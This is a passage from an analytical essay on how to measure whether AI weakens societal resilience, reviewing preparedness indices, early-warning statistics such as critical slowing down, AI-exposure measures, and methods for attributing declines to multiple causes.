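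The Fund for Peace wrote that the index "did not predict this and nor does it try", since it measures pressures on states. That is a fair defence against anyone who expected a date, but the same report presents the index as a tool for early warning of conflict, and Libya's rank of 111th could hardly have warned readers. Brookings' *Index of State Weakness in the Developing World* carries a similar disclaimer about predicting collapse.

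An index of resilience needs to predict how well states come through an upheaval, even if it cannot predict the upheaval. The record is mixed. Syria had a much worse score than Tunisia beforehand and fared much worse. But Libya and Tunisia had nearly the same score, and two years later Libya was 8 points worse. Libya also suffered a larger shock, which included foreign air strikes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resilience.

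INFORM has no original scores for 2010 because the initiative began in 2012, and the Joint Research Centre (2014) published the first version of the method in January 2014. Researchers could calculate 2010 scores from old data, but the people who chose the indicators already knew which countries had collapsed, so those scores would not fairly test whether the index can predict collapse.

### Did preparedness scores predict COVID-19 deaths?

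COVID-19 was a good test of the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which was published only weeks before the disease appeared. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security released it in October 2019. The index gives each of 195 countries a score out of 100 for its capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and for related matters such as the quality of its government. The United States came first, with 83.5.

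Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, compared scores on the Global Health Security (GHS) index with outcomes in the first six months of the pandemic. In 26 countries, the expected number of infected air passengers from China explained about 63% of the variation in how quickly a case was detected, once they excluded Nepal as an outlier. The GHS score explained very little. Countries with higher scores reported somewhat more deaths per million people, with a correlation of 0.31 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). When they allowed for age, the GHS score had no significant effect, while each extra percentage point of the population over 65 was associated with a 10% higher death rate.

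The Joint External Evaluation, a World Health Organization (WHO) assessment of similar capacities, correlated strongly with the GHS Index (0.82) and predicted deaths no better. The two measures had good construct validity in the sense of agreeing with each other, but on this evidence neither predicted deaths well.

Haider and colleagues had to use reported COVID-19 deaths as their outcome, and these depend on more than preparedness. Rich countries tend to score well on preparedness and to have old populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed old people. Well-prepared countries also count deaths more accurately. One post-mortem study in Zambia put actual COVID-19 deaths at ten times the reported number.

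Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. In place of reported deaths they used excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, as estimated by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). They then divided by the deaths a country would have had if each of its age groups had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

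mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ (American death rate in age group × people in age group)

Suppose two countries each have a million people and 2,100 excess deaths. At American death rates for each age group, the older country would have had 2,800 deaths and the younger one 1,450. The ratios of actual to expected deaths are 0.75 and 1.45, so the older country did far better, although the deaths per million are identical.

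| Estimate of excess deaths | Adjusted for | Link with a higher GHS score |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | Nothing | Slightly more deaths (correlation 0.11, not significant) |
| IHME | Age | Fewer deaths (correlation −0.39) |
| IHME | Age and income | Ratio lower by 0.21 for every 5 points |
| WHO | Age and income | No clear link (0.07 higher) |
| *The Economist* | Age and income | No clear link (0.01 higher) |

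The large change from the first row to the second shows that the raw correlation was poor evidence against the index. The effect in the third row is also substantial, given an average ratio of 1.79. The paper reports two slightly different confidence intervals for this effect, but both exclude zero.

The last two rows are a serious problem. Many poor countries have no reliable death records, so each group estimated deaths there with a statistical model. In countries that score below 40 on the index, the IHME estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too much on reported deaths. They may be right, but the association then depends on trusting one model in the countries with the least data. Three of the eight researchers worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which is a reason for outsiders to replicate the result.

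An index's correlation with outcomes also depends on when and where it is tested. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger European Union countries and the UK, the index's correlation with death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, absent by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021. The Public Health Communication Centre, a New Zealand research group, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality outside island jurisdictions but had no meaningful relationship with it on islands. Islands can close their borders, and an index that gives little credit for this is missing part of what it should measure.

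The dispute leaves open whether the index as a whole predicts deaths. The part called "risk environment", which covers government effectiveness, inequality and infrastructure, did predict them with all three estimates. Its correlation with the IHME-based ratio was −0.59, stronger than that of the whole index, while the indicator for emergency response operations had almost no correlation (−0.03). The United States ranked first on the index but had only the 41st lowest mortality ratio of 57 high-income countries. General quality of government may matter more than plans for a specific emergency. That would make it harder to measure AI's effects, because quality of government changes slowly and for many reasons, and an index that predicts deaths because it reflects quality of government will be slow to show any effect of AI.

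An index of resilience to AI would face the same counting problem, because a country that investigates cyberattacks thoroughly will report more of them and appear less resilient. The index is also unlikely to get a test as good as a pandemic that reached nearly every country at once.

### When governments aim at the score

Once a score affects a government's reputation or funding, the government has a reason to raise it in the easiest way available. The GHS Index relies on public documents, so it can miss capacities that nobody has written up, as Ledesma and colleagues acknowledge. Conversely, a health ministry could gain points by publishing a plan that its staff have never read.

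Designers cannot prevent this by asking governments not to compete. The WHO meant its evaluation to help each country track its own progress, but Haider and colleagues note that politicians compared their countries' scores with those of neighbouring countries.

The formula affects which improvements a country has an incentive to make. With an arithmetic mean, the country with uneven scores gains 3.3 points whether it raises its institutions from 90 to 100 or its economic buffers from 10 to 20, so it will choose whichever is cheaper. With a geometric mean, it gains 1.5 points for the institutions and 11.2 for the buffers. This is a good practical reason to prefer the geometric mean for scores of strength, even without proof that it describes how societies fail.

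Another safeguard is to collect a few related measures, keep them out of the index, and compare them with it. If the index rises because the number of published emergency plans doubles, but staff do no better in unannounced tests kept out of the index, the rise probably reflects little gain in resilience.

### An assessment designed for AI risks

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (SCAF; Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapted this approach to AI. AI developers test whether a model could help someone carry out an attack, but the harm also depends on the country where it happens. A developer that knew a country had weak cyberdefences could, for example, make its model refuse more requests there.

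The framework sorts indicators into three groups and, so far, covers two categories of risk.

| | What it covers | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely or worse | Reliance on digital services | Population health, crowding, presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Means of responding and recovering just after a shock | Incident response teams, security staff | Stockpiled medicines, trained responders |
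| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce risk over the longer term | Training of future specialists, security standards | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

Vulnerability and coping capacity overlap, since a shortage of hospital beds could count toward either. Gandhi and colleagues considered a cleaner definition of vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did nothing. They decided it would be too hard to apply. They also considered adding loss of control over AI as a third risk, but left it out because the definitions were not ready.

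An application of the framework to Australia used public data and did not attempt an overall score. That seems sensible, because indicators on the same topic gave conflicting results. The GHS Index ranked Australia fifth in the world on health care, yet the country had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6. An international index put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Any average of such figures would depend mostly on the weights chosen. A total would also have counted the GHS score for risk communication twice, because it appears under both coping and adaptive capacity.

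The trial's main difficulty was the lack of a baseline, because Gandhi and colleagues had not defined an adequate level of resilience or collected the same figures for other countries. About 30% of Australian businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyberattacks, compared with an OECD average of about 20%, but the difference could mean weaker defences, more attackers or better detection. Many of the other sources were rankings, in which a country can rise because others get worse. The trial could still identify specific gaps that a minister can act on without knowing Australia's total score, including gaps in medical stockpiles, DNA screening and the cybersecurity workforce.

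Some difficulties would remain even with better data. Gandhi and colleagues draw on a 2020 critique of resilience indicators, in which Samantha Copeland and colleagues argue that such a framework is never neutral. It assumes that measuring conditions today can help prevent harm later. Its builders must also decide which variables matter most, although they can seldom see how these depend on one another and communities differ in the risks they will accept. Resilience itself also involves a tension, because coping means preserving a system while adapting means changing it. One country might prepare for a cyberattack by keeping its cash machines running, and another by replacing them with offline digital payments. Whoever sets the weights decides which country scores higher. Gandhi and colleagues therefore want affected communities to help choose the risks and priorities.

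SCAF's indicators describe how well a country could withstand attacks that AI makes easier. SCAF does not estimate what the country's resilience would have been without AI, so it cannot show that AI caused a loss of resilience. If Australia has too few responders trained to handle chemical attacks, for example, the cause could be a budget cut made long before chatbots existed.

If the assessment were repeated every year or two, Australia's earlier results would serve as a baseline. The assessors would need to keep the same indicators and use actual levels, such as the 15% of government bodies, instead of ranks. They would then know the direction of change but not its cause. To get closer to the cause, they could add measures of dependence, such as how much work staff can do without AI, and compare sectors that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late. Gandhi and colleagues suggest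 extending the framework to cover over-reliance on AI and loss of skill.

Without such additions, repeated scores could rise while resilience falls. SCAF counts AI-enabled early warning and cyberdefence as adaptive capacity, which makes sense for resilience to AI-assisted attacks. But a country that automated its emergency services would score higher each year, even if its dispatchers were forgetting how to send out ambulances without the automated system.

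## Looking for falling resilience in time series

Societies regularly recover from small disturbances such as power cuts, bank outages and political scandals. A society that takes longer to recover than it used to may also have become less able to withstand a large disturbance. Ecologists and climate scientists have turned this idea into a statistical method that needs only one long series of readings, so researchers don't have to build an index or choose weights. The method is attractive for testing Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis because it is designed to detect an approaching threshold, which an index cannot do.

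### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

A tipping point is a level of stress at which a system changes abruptly to a different state. The usual picture is a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after a small push. If the bowl becomes shallower, the ball rolls back more slowly, and a smaller push can send it over the rim. Researchers call this slower return critical slowing down. It begins before the system changes state, so in principle it could serve as a warning.

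The simplest mathematical version is

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise

Here x is the distance from normal, φ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step, and the noise consists of new random disturbances with variance σ². The correlation between successive readings, or lag-1 autocorrelation, equals φ, so each reading resembles the previous one more closely as φ rises towards 1.

The swings also grow, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. Once the swings reach a steady size, their variance V is the same from one step to the next, so V = φ²V + σ², which gives V = σ²/(1 − φ²).

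| φ | Steps until half of a disturbance has gone | Variance | Total loss from a shock of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33σ² | 20 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26σ² | 100 |

The last column is the sum of the shortfalls at every step, similar to Bruneau's area. By that measure, slower recovery is a loss of resilience even without a tipping point.

A rise in variance alone does not show that recovery has slowed, because larger disturbances also raise variance. If φ stays at 0.5 but the disturbances double in size, the variance rises from 1.33σ² to 5.33σ². Researchers therefore look for a rise in both autocorrelation and variance.

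Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, give a simple model of how a society could reach a tipping point. Each person is either content with the way things are (−1) or wants change (+1), and A is the average:

A(next year) = tanh(P + c × A(this year) + noise)

P is how serious people think the society's problems are, c is how strongly people follow one another, and the function tanh keeps A between −1 and 1. Near equilibrium, this equation behaves like the simpler one with φ = c(1 − A²). The table shows how φ changes as problems get worse in a very conformist society and in a less conformist one.

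| Share who want change | φ when c = 1.5 | φ when c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 50% | Opinion never settles here | 0.90 |

In the very conformist society, the autocorrelation φ reaches 1 when about 21% of people want change. If problems get any worse, that share jumps to about 96%. In the other society, φ also rises a lot, but opinion shifts without a jump however bad the problems become. A researcher who saw only the rising autocorrelation could not tell which society it came from.

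### How to test a record for slowing

Researchers can't observe φ directly, so they estimate it from a time series. Each step in the estimation involves a choice that can create or hide a trend.

| Step | Choice in the Pueblo study | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the long-term trend | Subtract a smooth curve with a bandwidth of 30 years | Too stiff a curve leaves growth in the data, which looks like autocorrelation; too flexible a curve removes slow recoveries |
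| Decide where to stop | Date the start of each collapse by eye and leave out what follows | Including the first years of a collapse raises both indicators |
| Calculate autocorrelation and variance in a moving window | 60 years at a time | Short windows give erratic figures; long ones leave few independent figures |
| Measure the trend in each indicator | Kendall's tau | Overlapping windows can produce a strong trend by chance |
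| Compare the trend with chance | 1,000 randomised series for each period | The comparison does not show how often societies that survive have the same trend |

Kendall's tau is the share of all pairs of figures in which the later one is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. For autocorrelations of 0.20, 0.30, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.50, nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so tau is 0.8. Even a tau this high can be weak evidence of a trend, because neighbouring 60-year windows share 59 years, so one unusual decade can push up dozens of figures in a row. To allow for this, researchers generate random series with the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations as the real one, and count how often these have a higher tau.

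The randomised series cannot reveal a change in data collection. Suppose public trust has a true monthly autocorrelation of 0.8, and polling error has the same variance as trust. The published figures then have an autocorrelation of only 0.4, because half their variance is error. If pollsters start interviewing four times as many people, the autocorrelation rises to 0.64, although trust recovers no more slowly than before. The variance of the published figures falls at the same time, which is another reason to require a rise in both indicators.

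### Pueblo villages and Neolithic farmers

Scheffer and colleagues studied farming societies in what is now the southwestern United States between about AD 500 and 1300. Tree rings in timber from their buildings show when people felled each tree, so the number felled each year is a rough record of construction. The researchers reasoned that insecurity and unrest would disrupt building, and that the counts would therefore partly reflect how people felt about the existing order. The record covers five transformations, most of which brought new settlement patterns, architecture and pottery.

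Autocorrelation and variance both rose over the decades before four of the five. Combining the periods, Scheffer and colleagues estimated a probability of 0.0038 that chance alone would produce such rises in autocorrelation. The result held when they varied the smoothing and the window length.

They also had a yearly estimate of how much of the land had a climate suitable for maize. Bad years occurred throughout the record, usually without a transformation. Two of the societies broke up in poor years that were milder than some they had already survived. The accumulative hypothesis would predict this, since a weakened society can fall to a shock no larger than one it once absorbed. In a third case, construction declined before the drought began.

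The exception was the final and most dramatic transformation, in the late 1200s, when all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region. Autocorrelation showed no clear trend beforehand, so the pattern from the four earlier cases would have given no warning. The climate had turned sharply worse, and Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to climate and outside pressures, though they allow that the record may be too short and noisy to reveal a signal.

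Yet *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) found a warning in part of the same region. The study compared Mesa Verde, which everyone left, with Zuni, where people stayed but moved into large planned towns within a generation. The data were too coarse for autocorrelation, so the researchers measured how much settlements differed in size. These differences grew before both transformations. Differences in the size of public buildings, which stood in for religious and political institutions, grew only at Mesa Verde.

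Spielmann and colleagues conclude that Zuni's institutions managed the change. That is plausible, but two cases cannot establish it. Villages can also become more unequal in size because migrants prefer some of them, which is different from the slow recovery the theory describes.

*Early warning signals of demographic collapse* (Downey and Haas, 2017) studied farming populations in Neolithic Europe, which grew rapidly and then fell. It inferred population from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period. Autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse in seven of nine regions. Because each radiocarbon date is uncertain, adding many together blurs neighbouring years and can itself produce autocorrelation. Downey and Haas simulated this and other distortions, such as uneven sampling and the decay of remains, and judged them unlikely to explain the result.

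### False alarms and missed collapses

The Pueblo and Neolithic researchers chose societies they already knew had collapsed or been transformed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how this can mislead. They simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a threshold, and kept conditions constant so that nothing was weakening it. In 266 runs, the population collapsed by chance. These runs were more likely than the others to show rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand.

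A population that reaches the threshold by chance must do so through a quick series of losses, which looks like slow recovery in the data. This apparent slowing would be useless as a warning, because populations that suffer the first few losses usually bounce back. The bias probably explains less of the Pueblo result, since the rises there lasted for decades.

The larger gap in the evidence is the rate of false alarms, meaning how often the signal appears in societies that don't collapse. The Pueblo and Neolithic studies found a signal before roughly 80% of collapses. Suppose 10 societies in 100 will collapse, and 8 of those show the signal first. About 64% of alarms would be correct if 5% of the other 90 societies also showed the signal, but only 18% would be if 40% of them did.

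Every Pueblo period in the study ended in a transformation, so the study cannot be used to estimate the rate of false alarms. Researchers studying Neolithic communities also looked for signals first and then tried to predict collapses from them, with remarkable accuracy according to *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016). But nine regions are too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably.

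Stock market records are long enough to count both correct and false alarms. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) found no slowing before crashes in three American and two European markets, although variance did rise. Over 115 years of the Dow Jones index, they found 16 episodes of strongly rising variance. Nine were linked to crises, with three months to five years of warning, and seven were false alarms.

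Guttal and colleagues suggest that the shocks had become larger while recovery stayed as fast as before. Share prices may also be a poor place to look for slow recovery. If prices returned to normal slowly and predictably, traders could profit by betting on the return, and their bets would speed it up.

*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews other systems in which the method fails. A large enough shock can overwhelm a system that has not weakened. In some models, variance falls before a collapse. In a model of juveniles, adults and predators, the signal appeared only in the number of juveniles.

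Another of their examples resembles the cascades in Kasirzadeh's account. When neighbouring places affect one another, a failure in one can spread to all of them while each, taken alone, is still far from its own threshold. The whole system then changes state without slowing down first. If AI-related failures spread between institutions this way, a search for slowing could miss the danger.

Slowing may not be a useful warning of collapse, even where theory predicts it. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, analysed temperatures from ten honey bee hives in Italy. Parasitic mites infested five of the hives, and four of those collapsed. Mathematical models of bee colonies predict slowing before a collapse, and variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives.

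However, the surviving hives often showed similar trends. The table gives each indicator's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen collapsing hive as more at risk than a randomly chosen surviving one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
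| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Ten hives are too few for precise scores, and temperature is only a loose guide to a hive's population. But Proverbio and colleagues also simulated colonies whose size they knew exactly, and they needed about 1,600 days of readings to get a significant signal. A year of readings produced none that lasted. The best indicator for the real hives was a fall in average temperature, which is a reason to keep tracking the levels of things like staffing and savings alongside any test for slowing.

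Controlled experiments, which avoid the bias of studying only past collapses, show that critical slowing down is a real phenomenon. Boettiger and colleagues describe laboratory populations of yeast and cyanobacteria that recovered more slowly as experimenters pushed them towards a tipping point. In another experiment, researchers added a predator to one lake, left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison, and observed warning signals before the first lake changed. But the experimenters had good reason to expect a tipping point in these systems, and nobody has comparable grounds for expecting one in a court system or in public trust.

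Defenders can also reply that an unreliable warning is worth having if the response is cheap. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that a beekeeper could benefit from an imperfect warning a month early. Similarly, an unreliable warning might justify testing a hospital's emergency generator, but even a correct one might not leave time for larger repairs.

### What a modern society could measure

Archaeologists cannot time a society's recovery, so they have to infer its speed from fluctuations. A modern society can record when a disturbance began and when things returned to normal.

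| Disturbance | Time to record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Until 90% of affected customers have power again | Storms differ in severity |
| Bank outage | Until the bank has cleared delayed payments | Banks define outages differently |
| Market shock | Until the cost of trading returns to normal | Central banks may intervene |
| Scandal | Until trust in the institution returns to its earlier level | Polls are infrequent, and another scandal may come first |

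The length of record needed depends mainly on how often disturbances happen. Suppose the standard deviation of recovery times is about equal to their average, as it often is when a few incidents last very long. Researchers would then need about 160 incidents before a change and 160 after it for a 25% rise in the average to be twice its standard error. A large power company might record that many faults in weeks. A country with three major scandals a year would need more than 50 years of records on each side of the change.

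Inferring recovery from autocorrelation also requires many years of data. The standard error of an autocorrelation φ estimated from n readings is roughly √((1 − φ²)/n). Researchers would need about 126 monthly readings, or ten and a half years of data, from each of the two periods they compare for a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.7 to be twice its standard error. Even then, they would miss a real rise of that size about half the time. By late 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT, there were only about 48 monthly readings from the period of widespread chatbot use.

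More frequent readings help only if the disturbances fade quickly. If trust takes a year to recover from a scandal, daily polls mostly repeat one another and add little to what monthly polls show about the recovery.

Small disturbances can also be a poor guide to large ones. With AI, the water company described earlier restores the supply faster in nine storms out of ten but more slowly in the tenth, when the link fails. Its average recovery time falls from 36 hours to 26.6, so a chart of recovery times would show an improvement. If the link held for several years, the chart would not show the loss of the repair crew or of the engineers' skill. The company should record storms with a failed link separately, and run drills if too few such storms occur.

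Even a clear slowdown in recovery would not show that AI caused it. The value of φ is the same whether recovery is slow because engineers have forgotten how to work without AI, because the company has cut engineering jobs, or because the equipment is old. Proverbio and colleagues note that in ecology, too, these signals do not identify the mechanism behind a decline. Researchers can use an increase in φ to decide where to look, but to attribute it to AI they would need to compare, for example, similar power companies that adopted AI at different times.

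### Treating democracies like machines that wear out

Engineers often track the condition of an ageing machine's parts to estimate when one will fail. *Trajectory-Aware Reliability Modeling of Democratic Systems* (Zaytsev, Kuskova and Coppedge, 2026) proposes doing the same for democracies. It treats institutions as the parts and tracks their condition with 15 indicators from the Varieties of Democracy project, which rates countries every year on matters such as clean elections and civil participation. The data cover 139 countries for about 35 years.

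The model first learns which indicators help predict later changes in others. For example, weaker courts might precede less competitive elections. It then uses these links to forecast all the indicators over the next five years. The risk of failure is the probability that an indicator will fall below a fixed threshold, which Zaytsev and colleagues set at the 20th percentile of the training data.

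Unlike the Pueblo and Neolithic studies, this approach uses data that include countries whose institutions did not fail, so researchers can count false alarms. It also tests part of the accumulative hypothesis, that damage spreads from one institution to another. If damage does spread this way, a model that includes the links between institutions should predict failures better than one that uses only each institution's current condition.

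Zaytsev and colleagues compared their model with two standard ones that estimate risk from current conditions, and the results were mixed. Their model beat the first, a Cox model, on most indicators. The second, a simpler yearly hazard model, did better than theirs on several, including clean elections and civil participation. Their model beat both on others, such as the effectiveness of local government and whether officials are elected. Links between institutions therefore seem to help predict some failures, while the current score is a better guide to others.

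The model counts a score below the 20th percentile as a failure, but a country can fall below that threshold without any collapse. The model also does not estimate how a country would get through a shock, so a forecast of stable scores does not show that the country is resilient. The links it learns are predictive and may not be causal. For instance, experts supply many of the ratings, and an expert who comes to distrust a government might lower several scores over a few years, which would look like damage spreading between institutions.

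AI is not among the 15 indicators. Researchers could add a measure of how much each government relies on AI, but they would have only about four yearly readings per country since ChatGPT appeared. They would also need to rule out that governments already in decline adopt AI faster, for example to replace officials who have left.

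## Separating AI from other causes

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hospitals were still working through backlogs from the pandemic, and central banks were raising interest rates. Social media had been changing how people got their news for over a decade, and many countries were already bitterly divided over politics. Any of these could have weakened a society's resilience, and because they overlapped with the spread of AI, researchers cannot observe what would have happened without AI.

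Rising AI use during a decline in resilience is weak evidence that AI caused the decline. For example, American local governments plan roads and services with the American Community Survey. Its 2025 figures came out six weeks late and the next release had no date, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*. The trouble began with a government ban on certain methods of protecting respondents' privacy, but on a chart it would look like an information system weakening as AI spread.

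### Measuring the dose

If AI caused a decline, the decline should usually be larger where people use AI more. To check this, researchers need to measure how much each group has used AI. They can estimate what AI could do in each job, ask companies whether they use it, or count conversations in AI developers' records.

Exposure scores estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do. For the best-known set, by Eloundou and colleagues, people and GPT-4 rated whether a language model, alone or with additional software, could help with each task. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that such scores don't record whether workers use AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.64 between the scores and Anthropic's measure of observed use across 756 occupations, so either measure accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Some of that agreement may arise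 because Anthropic's economists have used the same ratings to construct their measure.

The scores may also reflect things other than AI. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) cites Lambert and Schindler's argument that the scores are correlated with remote work and the use of other software. If offices have become worse at training new staff since 2020, a study using these scores could wrongly attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

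In company surveys, firms report whether they actually use AI. In the US Census Bureau's fortnightly survey, the share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Earlier figures are not comparable because that November the Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes was about 12% in September 2025 and about 30% by February 2026. Some of that increase may be real growth, but it is hard to tell how much, because the question changed and a government shutdown interrupted the survey just before the change.

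In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering yes barely changed. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

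Adoption figures also depend heavily on who answers the survey. In the table below, the first two rows come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data. The third comes from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), and the last from The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

| Who the figure describes | When | Share using AI |
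|---|---|---|
| US firms, each counted equally | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals, asked about generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme | August 2026 | 86% |

Developers' usage data show which tasks people bring to AI, in far more detail than a survey could, but each developer sees only its own customers. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude, about nine times their 3.4% share of American employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but produce 0.7% of conversations.

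Yin and Ogut tested how much this matters by estimating AI's effect on employment repeatedly, changing only the source of the conversation counts. With the earliest data from Claude's consumer version, an increase in exposure of one standard deviation went with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points. With the latest data, the fall was 0.22 points. With data from Claude's business customers, higher exposure went with higher employment instead. They then adjusted the counts to match each occupation's share of the workforce. This reduced the estimated effect by 93% for the Claude measure, so that it was no longer distinguishable from zero, and by 42% for a measure from Microsoft Copilot, which remained significant.

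That adjustment cannot correct for which tasks people within an occupation bring to the platform. Usage data also tend to miss the people AI replaces. A translator who loses her job to AI no longer uses the platform for translation work, so her occupation may look less exposed just as its workers are losing their jobs.

All three measures also fail to record how much an institution depends on AI, which matters for a study of resilience. A hospital that uses AI to plan its wards and one that uses it to draft a newsletter both count as users. A better measure would be the share of an institution's work that would stop if its AI stopped. Few institutions record this, so researchers should at least repeat their analysis with two or three of the available measures and report whether the result changes.

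### Effects that reach everyone

If researchers can measure how much each group was exposed to AI, they can use a difference-in-differences comparison, which compares the change in a heavily exposed group with the change in a lightly exposed one. This method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Researchers can partly check this assumption by looking at earlier years. The method also assumes that AI did not affect the lightly exposed group.

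The second assumption is a serious problem here. Suppose employers use AI heavily in one town and hardly at all in another, and researchers measure the share of residents in each town who believe official flood warnings. Suppose also that a scandal at the weather service lowers that share by 2 points in each town, and that fabricated warnings made with AI lower it by another 8 points in each, because residents of both towns see the same videos.

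| | Heavy AI use | Little AI use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 60% | |
| After | 60% | 50% | |
| Total change | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Change caused by AI | −8 | −8 | 0 |

The comparison gives an effect of zero, although AI caused most of the decline in both towns. It would work well for harm that stays where people use AI, such as engineers losing a skill. If local use had caused a further 3-point decline in the first town, the comparison would have detected only those 3 points, and not the 8 that AI caused in both towns.

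Changes in prices, such as higher interest rates caused by AI investment, can reach both groups in the same way. So can changes in norms. For example, the belief that junior staff are not worth training can spread to firms that have no AI to replace them.

Spillovers can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose two banks are the same size, and one adopts AI and takes 5% of the other's customers. The first bank grows by 5% and the second shrinks by 5%, so comparing them would suggest that AI produced a 10% gain, even though their combined number of customers has not changed.

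One remedy is to measure exposure to AI where the harm occurs. In the flood example, researchers could count how many fabricated warnings each resident had seen, instead of asking whether local employers used AI. They could also compare whole countries, which would capture effects that spread within a country. But there are fewer countries than towns, countries differ from each other in more ways, and videos also spread across borders.

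### When a decline needs several causes

Suppose a forged video of a bank's chief executive admitting insolvency causes a run, but only because the bank's reserves are thin. The run would not have happened without the video or without the thin reserves, so each accounts for 100% of it, and the shares sum to 200%.

Neither share is a mistake. Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases that have several causes, and *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* describes one advantage, that the harm can be prevented in more than one way. A regulator could have stopped the run by requiring larger reserves, even if it could not have stopped the video.

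Adding shares from separate studies can also overstate the causes' combined share, because each study divides by a different total. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, one exposure adds 20% to the normal number of cancers and another adds 60%, and nobody has both. A study of the first exposure that ignores the second would attribute 20/120, or 17%, of cases to it. A similar study of the second would attribute 60/160, or 37.5%. These sum to 54%, but together the exposures account for only 80/180, or 44%. Adding AI's share from one study to interest rates' share from another risks the same error.

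People often want shares that sum to 100%, for instance to divide the cost of repairs. One way to get them is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. A cause's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the causes are introduced one at a time, across every possible order. Suppose the chance of a run in a given month is as follows.

| | No forged video | Forged video |
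|---|---|---|
| Ample reserves | 1% | 2% |
| Thin reserves | 4% | 20% |

Together the two causes add 19 percentage points. If the video comes first, it adds 1 point and the thin reserves then add 18. If the thin reserves come first, they add 3 points and the video then adds 16. Averaged over the two orders, the video adds 8.5 points and the reserves add 10.5, which sum to 19.

The rule doesn't specify how to list the causes, and the shares depend on the list. If an actual run also needed the absence of deposit insurance, listing that as a third cause would reduce the video's share from a half to a third, although the video was just as necessary as before. The rule also doesn't account for one cause producing another. If the bank had cut its reserves because an AI system forecast steady withdrawals, neither cause would have been present without AI, and AI would be responsible for all 19 points.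 Finally, the rule requires all four figures in the table, and estimating them is harder than applying the rule.

Two other methods divide the total differently. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) uses a single order of causes. This makes sense when one cause clearly came first, such as reserves that had been thin for years. The method in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives shares to combinations of causes, so it would attribute the run to the video and the thin reserves together. That is the most informative answer for a policymaker, because it shows that removing either cause would have prevented the run.

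The attributable loss defined earlier does not require dividing the loss among causes, because it leaves other causes as they would have been without AI. If the reserves would have been thin anyway, the video's effect is 16 points. Other causes may have equally large effects, so reports should never present such a figure as AI's share of a fixed total.

### What climate science can do

Climate scientists also have only one world to observe, yet they can estimate how much warming has raised the risk of a particular kind of heatwave or flood. They use the fraction of attributable risk:

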